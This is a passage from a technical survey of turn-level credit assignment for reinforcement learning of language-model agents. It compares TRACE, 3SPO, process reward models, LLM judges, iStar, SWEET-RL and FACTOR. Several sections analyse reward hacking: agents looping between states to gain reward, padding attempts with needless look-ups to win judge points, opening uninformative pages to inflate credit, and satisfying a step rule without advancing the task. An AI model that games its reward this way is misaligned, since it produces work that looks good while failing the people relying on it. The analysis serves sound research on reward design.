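The experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model and three seeds. HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, against 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, the figures were 73.8% for HCAPO, 66.1% for GRPO and 72.8% for GiGPO. Spreading the hindsight credit across neighbouring turns raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9%. That gain of 5.5 points was much larger than HCAPO's 0.6-point lead over GiGPO, so at least on this benchmark, spreading credit across turns helped more than locating it more precisely.

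Small differences between results from different papers mean little. Tan and colleagues copied their baseline results from earlier papers. Fang and colleagues report 89.5% for GiGPO on the same benchmark with the same model, which differs from the GiGPO figure that Tan and colleagues use by more than HCAPO's lead. Baselines with the same name can also work differently. Chen and colleagues explain that the PPO baseline in the GiGPO paper calculates advantages separately within each response, so it doesn't pass value from one turn to the next, whereas their own version of PPO does.

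An agent can't use HCAPO's hindsight term to gain credit from a failed attempt, because the term multiplies the true outcome. In a successful attempt, however, it can increase a turn's credit by making that turn's action more predictable than the others. Tan and colleagues found that the share of actions with low hindsight scores fell during training, which they interpret as the agent learning to avoid redundant actions. The share would also fall if the agent only became more predictable. WebShop attempts averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which is better evidence that the agent took fewer redundant actions.

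### TRACE and the telescoping claim

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure whether each tool call makes the correct answer easier to predict. Their method is for search tasks with short, known answers. A frozen copy of the initial model reads the conversation after each tool call and computes $\bar\ell_k$, the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon=0.1$ in the main experiments. The value of the conversation so far and the credit for the next turn are

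$$V_k=\log d_0-\log d_k,\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log d_k-\log d_{k+1}$$

Suppose the gap starts at 2.1. A redundant search leaves it unchanged, opening a useful document halves it to 1.05, and opening a decisive one reduces it to 0.2. The three calls receive 0, 0.69 and 1.66 points, a total of 2.35. The credits telescope, so the total depends only on the first and last gaps. Tao and colleagues conclude that the agent can't increase its total reward by adding redundant turns.

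This is correct for the sum of the one-step credits, but three features of the method limit the protection it gives.

**TRACE doesn't subtract the final value.** That value is usually above zero at the end of an attempt, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. An agent that collects the decisive document and then gives the wrong answer keeps all 2.35 points. An agent could also gain points by opening pages that make the correct answer more predictable without supporting it, such as long lists of candidate names. The gap can't fall below $\epsilon$, so an agent that starts with a gap of 2.1 can gain at most 3.04 points.

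**The experiments don't use one-step credits.** A search may pay off only when the agent opens one of the results, so TRACE averages the credit over the current turn and the next two, with a discount of 0.8:

$$c_k=\frac{\delta_k+0.8\,\delta_{k+1}+0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}$$

Near the end of an attempt, the average includes fewer turns. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that exact telescoping applies only to the one-step version. Adding up the $c_k$ of an attempt with at least five tool calls shows how much each $\delta$ contributes to the total:

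| When the gain occurs | Weight in the total |
|---|---|
| First call | 0.41 |
| Second call | 0.74 |
| Middle calls | 1.00 |
| Second-to-last call | 1.15 |
| Last call | 1.71 |

The same document therefore adds about four times as much to the total if the agent opens it on the last call instead of the first, so the total no longer depends only on where the attempt starts and ends.

**The agent doesn't learn from the total.** TRACE adds each turn's credit directly to the advantage of that turn's tokens:

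$$\hat A=A^{\text{out}}+0.2\,r^{\text{turn}}$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}$ is the GRPO advantage, and $r^{\text{turn}}$ is $c_k$ plus, for the last three tool calls, a bonus or penalty based on the outcome. If the agent runs a useless search just before it opens the decisive document, the search gets a third of the credit for opening the document, about 0.54 points in the example. Opening the document then gets less credit, so the sum may stay the same, but training still reinforces the useless search, as it did in the versions of RUDDER that learned only from immediate rewards.

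This arrangement may also encourage the agent to keep searching, because a further tool call can earn turn credit by bringing in more evidence, while the final answer gets only outcome credit. Tao and colleagues found that attempts began to lengthen earlier and lengthened faster with TRACE than with GRPO, which they attribute to more useful exploration. However, attempt lengths alone don't show how many of the additional calls were useful.

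TRACE nevertheless improved real outcomes in comparisons where every method used the same data and tools and the models began with no search training. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

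TRACE also scored higher than GRPO on three open-web benchmarks. GiGPO, which had clearly beaten GRPO on household and shopping tasks, did worse on these benchmarks. Open-ended searches probably return to the same state less often, so GiGPO has fewer actions to compare.

The ablations give little support to the idea that telescoping caused the improvement. With the smaller model, crediting the raw change in log-probability, which also telescopes, raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.0% to 32.4%. Dividing each change by the remaining gap gave 34.6%, even though these credits don't telescope, and the log-ratio version reached 35.5%. Scaling progress by the remaining gap seems to matter more. The version that doesn't telescope is also hard to exploit, because a loop loses credit. Reducing the gap from 2 to 1 earns 0.5 points, but letting it return to 2 loses 1 point. All of these were single training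 runs, and Tao and colleagues advise readers to treat small differences only as indications.

Averaging over the largest number of turns tested reduced accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO, perhaps because it credited actions for later progress that was only loosely related to them. The method also needs a short correct answer, which limits the tasks it can be used for. A programming task may have many correct solutions spread over several files, so the probability of one particular solution may not measure progress.

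### Learned estimates of progress

Other methods train a model to estimate progress instead of using the probability of a known answer. SPA-RL is the closest relative of RUDDER. As Zhang describes it, an estimator assigns a progress value $p_t$ after each step, and the step earns the increase:

$$r_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$$

These increments add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. Without a final correction like RUDDER's, an agent that fails in a state where the task looks almost finished keeps the credit for reaching that state.

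*T2SPO* (2026) uses the same kind of difference, but its estimator predicts how far the agent still has to go, using a frozen, pretrained regression model with past successes as examples. The method adds this step credit to the reward for the whole task. *AttnSR* (2026) also adds to the outcome reward instead of redistributing it. It traces the model's attention backwards from the last step to decide which earlier steps get a share, then makes the shares positive or negative depending on how the outcome compares with others. Neither method has RUDDER's guarantee that the total reward equals the true return.

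Differences in progress stop telescoping if their weights change from state to state. In *3SPO* (2026), each state has a difficulty score $S$, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$\omega(s)\,R_{\text{novel}}(s')+\big(0.5-\omega(s)\big)\big(S(s)-S(s')\big)+0.5\,R_{\text{success}}(s')$$

The novelty reward is 1 when the agent reaches a state for the first time in the current attempt. The weight $\omega(s)$ is near 0.5 for rarely visited states and falls towards zero with more visits.

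Suppose an agent moves between a menu with a difficulty of 0.8 and a settings page with a difficulty of 0.3. The menu is familiar from earlier attempts, so its weight is 0.1, while the rarely visited settings page has a weight of 0.4. Moving to the settings page earns $0.4\times0.5=0.20$ points for progress, and going back loses only $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. Like the bicycle agent riding in circles, this agent gains reward on every lap, here 0.15 points. Four laps earn 0.60 points, more than the 0.5 points for completing the task.

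This loop yields a net gain only if the learner adds up the rewards, and the gain shrinks as repeated visits bring the two weights closer together. An agent can also gain reward by wandering. It can't collect the novelty reward twice for the same state, but moving from a rarely visited page to a new one can earn almost 0.5 points, about as much as finishing the task.

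## Scoring each turn with a judge or a process reward model

A language model can read the transcript and score each turn, instead of working backwards from the final result. This model may be a process reward model, which has learned from examples to score intermediate steps, or a judge, which is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions.

Someone who reads a transcript often knows things that the final score doesn't show. Suppose a customer-service agent has to exchange a keyboard, and checking which versions are in stock raises its chance of success from 50% to 55%. If we only compared outcomes, we would need about 800 attempts with the check and 800 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. A person who knows the shop can see from a single transcript that the check was sensible. That person can also pick out the good turns in a failed attempt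 and rank four failed attempts that GRPO would treat as identical.

### Labels for individual steps

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes step labels that record whether a step is correct from those that record how likely the attempt is to succeed after it. For example, looking up the same order twice is correct but doesn't improve the chance of success, while a wrong guess may do no harm if the agent checks it later.

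In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained process reward models on human judgments of whether each step was correct. Such labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) estimated the chance of success automatically. Like VinePPO in the previous section, it samples $N$ continuations after step $t$. It records $c_j=1$ for each continuation that reaches the right answer and 0 for the others, then turns these results into a label for the step in one of two ways:

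$$l_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_j c_j,\qquad l_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j$$

Finally, it trains a model to predict the labels from the text.

If one of eight continuations is right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the hard label overrates steps from which the model succeeds only by luck, while the soft label underrates a sound step if the model is too weak to finish the problem. Labelling ten steps with eight continuations each also takes 80 extra solutions per problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which needs fewer because it finds the first error by binary search. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which avoids sampling continuations by deriving step labels from whether the final answer was correct, but those labels can't show which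 step went wrong.

VinePPO bases each credit directly on the real outcomes of sampled solutions. *Math-Shepherd*'s trained model can instead score new solutions without sampling, and so with little compute, but the score of a new step is only a prediction from its wording. In 2023, training with these scores raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from scoring individual steps.

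### Judges, rubrics and reference solutions

Dividing a chain of reasoning into steps is partly arbitrary, but an agent's transcript already consists of turns. A judge can score them using a rubric, a written list of criteria. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, call their version TARL. When a conversation ends, GPT-4.1 reads all of it together with the correct tool calls and gives every turn one of three scores:

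- **−1** for a major error, such as cancelling the wrong order. At most one turn per attempt can get this score.
- **0** for a minor problem that the agent later corrects, or for a consequence of the major error.
- **1** for a turn without problems.

Rubrics can also apply to final answers. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a judge to score each answer's quality, faithfulness and usefulness during training. On 100 reference attempts, the judge's verdicts agreed with human labels 89%, 83% and 81% of the time, respectively. This test doesn't measure how accurate the judge would be on attempts by an agent that had learned to get high scores from it.

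A model can also learn to score turns by comparing whole attempts. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic that is given the reference solution, which the agent never sees. In the paper's programming task, the agent gets a brief description of a function and can question a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds. Ten hidden tests then check its code. If the reference function treats negative inputs as zero, the critic has the information to score a question about negative inputs as useful. Without the reference, it could judge only whether the question sounded reasonable.

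The critic is itself a language model, $\pi_\theta$. It scores a response $a_t$ of $L$ tokens by how much more probable the response is under $\pi_\theta$ than under a frozen copy of the initial model:

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far and $c$ is the reference solution. Training the critic raises the total score of the better of two attempts at the same task relative to the worse one. For each turn, the agent then writes 16 candidate responses, the critic ranks them, and the agent learns to prefer one from the top half to one from the bottom half.

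### Rewards from probability ratios

SWEET-RL gets turn scores from comparisons of whole attempts, without labels for individual turns. Yuan and colleagues explain why probability ratios make this possible. Let a language model $\pi_\phi$ score a complete answer $y$ by

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes this score high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Let $q_t$ be the same expression for only the first $t$ steps, $y_{\le t}$. Then

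$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

We can prove this by splitting the ratio inside the average into a part for the steps already written and a part for the rest. The first part is fixed, and the second averages exactly 1 because multiplying $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves the probabilities under $\pi_\phi$, which sum to 1. So $q_t$ is an average of the scores the answer could still get, weighted toward the high ones, and lies between their ordinary average and their maximum.

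The reward for a step, called an implicit process reward, is $q_t-q_{t-1}$, which equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio for that step's tokens. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a step that is twice as probable under $\pi_\phi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

The equation for $q_t$ holds for any two language models, even if $\pi_\phi$ has learned nothing. It guarantees that the step rewards match the model's own score for the whole answer, but training determines whether that score matches the real outcome.

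PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), therefore keeps training the scorer during reinforcement learning. A checker marks the answers in each batch as right or wrong, and the scorer learns from those marks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME uses only problems with both right and wrong answers in the batch, and combines the implicit rewards with the outcome to compute advantages. Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1% over the starting model. That figure includes the benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit rewards.

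Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents. Their method, iStar, gives each turn a single reward, which compares the scorer with the latest saved version of the policy:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t})}$$

The scorer is trained on pairs of better and worse attempts. An action gets a positive reward if the scorer assigns it a higher probability than the policy did. The ratio of these two probabilities resembles the one in hindsight credit assignment.

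### Combining turn scores with the outcome

The same scores can have different effects depending on how training uses them. Suppose the keyboard agent makes four attempts of four turns each. In attempt A, it finds the order, lists the available keyboards, picks the wrong one and submits the exchange. A judge using TARL's rubric gives these turns 1, 1, −1 and 0, and the attempt fails. Attempt B succeeds with a score of 1 on every turn. In attempt C, the agent first looks up the wrong order but recovers and succeeds, with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Attempt D fails with scores of 1, −1, 0 and 0.

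We can combine the scores with the outcome in three ways:

- **Add them up.** TARL gives 10 points for success, subtracts 5 for a major error and adds up to 5 for the share of turns with a score of 1. (The paper states the factor for each such turn as $1/T$ in an attempt of $T$ turns, but its totals require $5/T$.) The attempts get −2.5, 15, 13.75 and −3.75 points, which GRPO then normalizes.
- **Keep two advantages.** iStar normalizes the outcomes across attempts to get $A^E$ and the turn scores across all turns in the group to get $A^S$. It then adds them as $A^E+\alpha A^S$.
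- **Use a gate.** The turn scores count only if the attempt succeeds. With a success-or-failure outcome $R$, the advantage is $A^E+\alpha R A^S$.

The table applies each rule to the judge's scores, with $\alpha=1$.

| Turn | Judge's score | Outcome only | Added up | Two advantages | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the order | 1 | −1 | −0.93 | −0.29 | −1 |
| A lists the keyboards | 1 | −1 | −0.93 | −0.29 | −1 |
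| A picks the wrong one | −1 | −1 | −0.93 | −3.12 | −1 |
| A submits the exchange | 0 | −1 | −0.93 | −1.71 | −1 |
| C looks up the wrong order | 0 | +1 | +0.93 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| C's other three turns | 1 | +1 | +0.93 | +1.71 | +1.71 |

Summing the scores hardly changes the advantages in this group, and every turn in an attempt still gets the same credit. Summing helps more when all four attempts fail, because the judge's scores can show which failures were better.

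Keeping two advantages puts most of the blame on picking the wrong keyboard. If $\alpha$ were above 1.41, the first two turns of the failed attempt would get positive credit. With the gate, the blame is no longer concentrated on the wrong choice, because the judge's scores aren't used when an attempt fails, but a failed attempt also can't gain credit by looking good to the judge. HCAPO, from the previous section, has this kind of gate. Liu, Wang and colleagues also say that final success should gate the credit for individual actions, but iStar's formula adds the turn advantages in failed attempts too.

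Tan, Qu and colleagues also tried giving PPO each turn's reward at the end of that turn. They set $\gamma=\lambda=1$, so a turn's credit is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the critic's prediction. Before that subtraction, the four turns of attempt A get −2.5, −3.75, −5 and 0, so listing the keyboards gets a large penalty and submitting the wrong exchange gets none. This version earned less reward during training than PPO without turn scores. The researchers suspect that turns after a major error got too little penalty and that the method relied too heavily on the judge's accuracy.

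### Results on new tasks

Three studies from 2025 compared training with and without turn scores and measured success on tasks outside the training set.

| Method and task | Comparison method | With turn scores |
|---|---|---|
| TARL, customer service | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| iStar, online shopping | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| iStar, visual box-pushing puzzle | 86.3% | 91.7% |
| SWEET-RL, programming | 34.4% | 40.4% |

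Tan, Qu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 synthetic tasks and tested it on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer. Training with the judge raised success by 2.6 percentage points over GRPO, or three of the 115 test tasks. Adding mathematics problems to the training raised success to 57.4% with the judge, but without it the result was about the same as GRPO's. For a smaller speech-capable model, trained on the mathematics problems both with and without the judge, the judge raised success from 31.3% to 36.5% in text conversations and from 34.8% to 37.4% in spoken ones. The judge improved the result in each of these comparisons, but each gain is small for a test of this size.

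iStar's gains are larger and average three training runs. The comparison method was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues report the best validation score from each run, which may make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. In a single-run comparison on the shopping task, outcomes alone gave 76.6%, adding the implicit rewards to the outcome gave 81.3%, and keeping two advantages gave 89.1%. On SOTOPIA, a test of social conversation, the paper reports improvements of 14% and 48%, but these are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale.

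SWEET-RL provides the clearest evidence that outside information helps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way succeeded on 40.4% of 1,000 new programming tasks, matching GPT-4o. A comparison method that learned from pairs of whole attempts, without a critic, reached 34.4%. When Zhou and colleagues hid the reference solution from SWEET-RL's critic, success fell to 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic.

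Access to the reference wasn't enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues also gave the reference to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't been trained for the task and had it choose among candidate responses. This helped only a little, and the model's choices were easily swayed by a response's length and format rather than its usefulness. This was a small model from 2024, so a current judge might do better.

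Researchers often test reward models by using them to choose among finished attempts, which takes less compute than training a policy. *ToolComp* (2025), for example, measures how well they pick the best of 30 attempts at a tool-use task. Choosing from a fixed set is easier than guiding training, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should evaluate these models by the policies they produce. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that the advantage of process rewards over outcome rewards is less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among answers.

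### What connects a turn score to the return

The methods in earlier sections estimate how much an action contributed to the actual return, even if they do so badly. A turn score is the rating a model gives a turn after reading some text, and its definition doesn't connect that rating to the return. Zhang therefore counts judges, process reward models and probability ratios, like critics, as proxies until researchers have checked them against real continuations or alternative actions.

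A wrong turn score can also do lasting harm. RUDDER subtracts unjustified credit at the end of an episode, and an ordinary critic at $\lambda=1$ adds noise but no bias. A judge's score has no such correction. With TARL's weights, if $p$ is the probability of success and $s$ the average number of points from turn scores, the expected total before normalization is

$$10p+s$$

A habit that earns two extra points from the judge is therefore worth as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Suppose the agent in attempt A also makes 16 correct but needless look-ups, and the judge scores each as 1. The total rises from −2.5 to −0.5 points, although the customer still gets the wrong keyboard. The cap of 5 points limits this gain, and a failed attempt still scores less than any success without a major error. A later section examines whether trained agents exploit such scores in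 practice.

PRIME and iStar keep training their scorers on real outcomes while the policy changes. If a habit gets high scores but appears as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, new training examples can lower its score. A fixed judge can't be corrected this way. SWEET-RL also keeps its critic fixed while the agent trains, and it doesn't use the real outcome to update the agent. When Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing the critic's score by response length, the agent wrote shorter and shorter responses, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

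## Does it help to locate credit in particular turns?

Most turn-level methods assume that agents learn slowly because the training signal doesn't identify which turns decided the outcome. Zhang supports this by arguing that when every turn gets the same advantage, the signal for each action in a 100-turn attempt is roughly 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn task. Others hold that giving every turn equal credit is the better default when a program checks only the final state, and that concentrating credit on a few turns does harm.

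Spreading credit evenly across turns trains the model in the right direction on average, as the section on final outcomes explained. Locating credit in particular turns therefore helps only if it reduces noise without adding bias that outweighs the benefit.

### Four ways to use the same attempts

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, make the most detailed case for even spreading. (They are a different team from the one behind SWEET-RL.) They trained Qwen3-14B on the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer and a program then compares the shop's database with the correct result. For each random seed, they collected one batch of 48 attempts from the untrained model. They then trained several copies of the model on that batch, changing only the reward or the way it became credit:

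- **Binary reward.** An attempt scores 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, and every turn gets the attempt's advantage.
- **Graded reward, spread evenly.** An attempt scores partial credit for the database changes it got right, and every turn gets the full advantage $A_i$.
- **Graded reward, progress turns.** The method divides $A_i$ among the turns in proportion to the database progress each one made.
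- **Graded reward, random turns.** The method uses the same shares but assigns them to random turns. This is the shuffled-credit control.

After one policy update, each copy attempted each of 19 held-out tasks four times. The table shows the average share of the required database changes that each copy got right.

| Training | Held-out score | Difference from even spreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | −0.041 |
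| Binary reward | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded, spread evenly | 0.563 | |
| Graded, progress turns | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded, random turns (four seeds instead of five) | 0.513 | −0.052 |

The rate of complete success followed the same pattern. It was 36.7% before training, 40.3% after training with credit spread evenly, and 34.0% after training with credit on progress turns.

Concentrating credit on random turns did about as well as concentrating it on progress turns, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from concentrating the credit and that the choice of turn matters less.

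The graded reward didn't need to be precise. A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) scored 0.560. Partial credit gives GRPO more groups of attempts to learn from, since about 90% had differing scores under the graded rewards, compared with 65% under the binary reward.

### Why an even share might win

To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and submit the exchange. Only the last call changes the database. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress occurred in a single turn, although success required five to eight tool calls. In every successful attempt, the final call used order, item or product numbers that earlier look-ups had returned. Assigning credit by visible progress therefore credits the submission but not the look-ups it depended on.

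Zhou and colleagues summarize the problem as the share of the necessary chain that the checker exposes:

$$V_d=\frac{k}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of necessary calls and $k$ is the number whose correctness the checker reveals. When $k = 1$ and $C$ is between five and eight, $V_d$ is between 0.12 and 0.20.

They then varied $V_d$ in a simulation. Each episode had 12 turns, some of them necessary, and a necessary turn counted only if the agent had also got all the earlier necessary turns right. Both methods assigned the same total credit. At five settings of $V_d$ from 0 to 1, the score with targeted credit minus that with even credit was −0.43, −0.36, −0.27, −0.11 and +0.36. Targeted credit began to score higher at a $V_d$ of about 0.81. For chains of 4 to 10 turns, this crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91.

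That threshold applies to methods that credit only what the checker exposes. The simulation gives targeted credit only to the exposed turns and the last necessary one. A learned critic or a set of sampled continuations can also credit a look-up, and Zhou and colleagues accept that such methods may help by covering more of the chain. They also tried to raise $V_d$ for a real model, Qwen3-8B, by marking the correct look-ups for the training algorithm. Concentrating credit still didn't beat spreading it evenly, so only the simulation supports the crossover.

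A call can also be necessary without deserving much credit. Suppose an exchange needs five calls, and any wrong call makes it fail. The agent gets each of the first four right 95% of the time and the last one right half the time. Its chance of success is 0.41 at the start and 0.43 after a correct first call, so that call has an advantage of only 0.02. A correct last call raises the chance from 0.5 to 1, an advantage of 0.5. An ideal method would therefore give most of the credit for a success to the last call.

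### Testing the design

Zhou and colleagues stopped after one update because each copy would otherwise have started collecting its own attempts, mixing the effect of credit with the effect of different data. This made the comparison clean, but it provides little evidence about a full training run. For example, the binary reward made the model worse after one update, but full training with GRPO on outcomes alone greatly improved the search agents in the TRACE experiments.

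The main experiment is also small. Putting credit on progress turns did worse than spreading it evenly in all five seeds, but a two-sided paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.09. The comparison between random and progress turns is even less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.10, so choosing the right turns could improve results by as much as 0.07, which is more than the entire loss from concentrating credit.

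Larger follow-up experiments support the finding that concentrating credit on particular turns hurts performance. On BFCL V3, a tool-use benchmark whose checker exposes about 40% of the chain, Qwen3-8B lost 0.036 with credit on the exposed turns and 0.034 with credit on random turns, over eight seeds. ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-family model, lost 0.048 with credit on the exposed turns, over 32 seeds.

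The main comparison also gave the methods unequal amounts of credit. Even spreading gives $A_i$ to every turn, so a ten-turn attempt gets a total of $10A_i$, while the concentrated versions divide a single $A_i$ among the turns. The researchers limited the size of each update, which removes much of this difference. They then tested the effect of total credit by training ToolACE-2-8B with 20 seeds and giving every version the same total, except ordinary even spreading. The table shows differences in the success rate.

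| Turns that get credit | Compared with ordinary even spreading | Compared with even spreading of the same total |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −0.081 | −0.048 |
| Turns the checker exposes (about 3) | −0.050 | −0.017 |
| The same number of random turns | −0.036 | −0.003 |
| All tool calls (5 to 6) | −0.023 | +0.010 |
| All turns, same total | −0.033 | |

Putting all the credit on one turn clearly hurts. Widening it from the exposed turns to all tool calls raised success by 0.027, so breadth matters too. Crediting only the exposed turns gave 0.050 lower success than ordinary even spreading, but the gap shrank to 0.017 when total credit was equal, and that remainder could be chance (t = −1.76). This suggests that the original comparison overstated the harm of moderate concentration.

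The 0.033 may reflect more than the size of the update. Dividing $A_i$ by the number of turns also reduces the weight of each turn in a long attempt relative to each turn in a short one, so the two versions of even spreading weight attempts differently.

The random control also spreads credit more widely than it appears to. In an attempt with $n$ turns, random placement gives each turn an average of $A_i/n$, the same as spreading the total evenly. Individual updates are noisier, but over many attempts every turn in the chain gets credit. The difference of only −0.003 in the table is consistent with this. A tie between progress turns and random turns therefore doesn't prove that placement is irrelevant, because credit for visible progress consistently leaves out the look-ups, random credit is right on average but noisy, and the two faults may do about equal harm.

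Zhou and colleagues also tested the standard remedy, which credits each turn with all the progress made from that turn onwards. The look-ups then share the credit for the submission, and only turns after the last progress get no credit. On BFCL with Qwen3-8B, this version scored highest of eight, 0.045 above credit on the exposed turns. It also scored 0.025 above spreading the same total evenly, but that difference was within the margin of error for five seeds. The study's evidence is therefore strongest against crediting only the turn where progress becomes visible, which the ordinary policy gradient in the first section doesn't do either.

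### Which targeted methods shuffled their credit?

Papers on targeted credit often support their claims by adding or removing a component. *BLPO* (2026) reports that WebShop success fell by 7.8 points when the method did not pool credit across equivalent actions. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) raised GiGPO's ALFWorld success from 87.5% to 89.8% by calibrating GiGPO's estimates for each action. In *TrajEvolve* (2026), removing step credit reduced performance less than removing the part that constructs better attempts.

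These comparisons show that a component is useful, but changing the component can also change how much credit the turns get, how noisy that credit is and how widely it spreads. The same problem affects an experiment in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026), which changed only the order in which steps from failed attempts compete for credit. The better order raised success by 3.3 points but also increased the number of steps that got credit.

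*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested whether any step credit would work by replacing a model's scores with a simple rule that credits valid actions if they have an effect and don't repeat an earlier result. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory more often, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The content of the credit clearly matters, but this control doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of location.

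In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran both of the controls needed here. Their method, FACTOR, restores the environment at two intermediate points and samples four continuations from each. It trains a value estimator on the results and credits each action with the change in estimated value it produces. The credits add up to the advantage of the whole attempt. The table shows success rates after 150 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds.

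| Credit for actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR's credits, shuffled | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| FACTOR's credits, in place | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

On WebShop, shuffled credit worked as well as correctly placed credit, so FACTOR's gain over equal credit there can't come from finding the right actions. The 1.2-point difference on ALFWorld is small for three seeds. On ScienceWorld, which has the longest tasks, correct placement added 4.0 points. Training there used only final success or failure, so placement can help even without intermediate feedback. FACTOR can credit actions that make no visible progress, such as a useful look-up, because its value estimates can rise after them.

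Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, found a similar benefit for search agents. They built questions with annotated supporting passages, so training could reward a search for finding new evidence. They compared several ways of using these annotations, all with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The scores are average F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones.

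| Use of the evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None, outcome only | 51.25 |
| Added to the attempt's overall reward | 52.64 |
| Credited to a search, but moved between attempts | 52.22 |
| Credited to the search that found it | 54.34 |

The third row shuffles credit differently, moving it between attempts at the same question while keeping it at the same search step. This tests whether credit has to follow the particular query that found the evidence. Correctly placed credit scored 2.1 points higher than this shuffle and 1.7 points higher than the overall reward, which spreads the same information evenly.

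This doesn't contradict the coverage study. Huang and colleagues kept the outcome advantage on every trained part of the response and added evidence credit to it, so no search's credit depended entirely on visible progress. They also supplied information that a final check doesn't contain.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives GiGPO's step advantage more weight, relative to the advantage of the whole attempt, on turns where the model's response was more surprising. Shuffling the scores that set these weights reduced ALFWorld success from 96.9% to 88.5%. A constant weight close to the average reached 92.4%, so nearly half of the drop came from random weights doing worse than constant ones, and a shuffled control alone would have exaggerated the benefit of adapting the weights. Each figure comes from a single training run.

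Equal credit did better than two more elaborate schemes in a rather different setting, *AEL* (2026), which adapts the tools and procedures around a model. Equal credit scored 2.13, while the other two scored −0.07 and −0.53 after the developers fixed bugs in the credit system. Those bugs had affected the earlier comparisons, so this is weak evidence about training language models.

### Measuring what a turn contributed

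FACTOR's use of restored states relates to the first of two results that Zhang proves about measuring credit. Return to the state $z$ just before a turn, and run both the action $a$ that the agent took and an alternative $a'$. Let the same policy finish the task in both branches, under the same rules, and average the difference in reward over many repetitions:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a']$$

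This average is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with the chosen alternative. If the current policy supplies the alternatives and also carries out the rest of the task, $\Delta$ is the advantage defined in the first section. With a different alternative, such as doing nothing, $\Delta$ measures a different kind of credit.

The restored state has to include everything that affects the result, not only the environment. Giving the model the same text again may not exactly reproduce its internal state. Zhang therefore recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure how much their results differ by chance.

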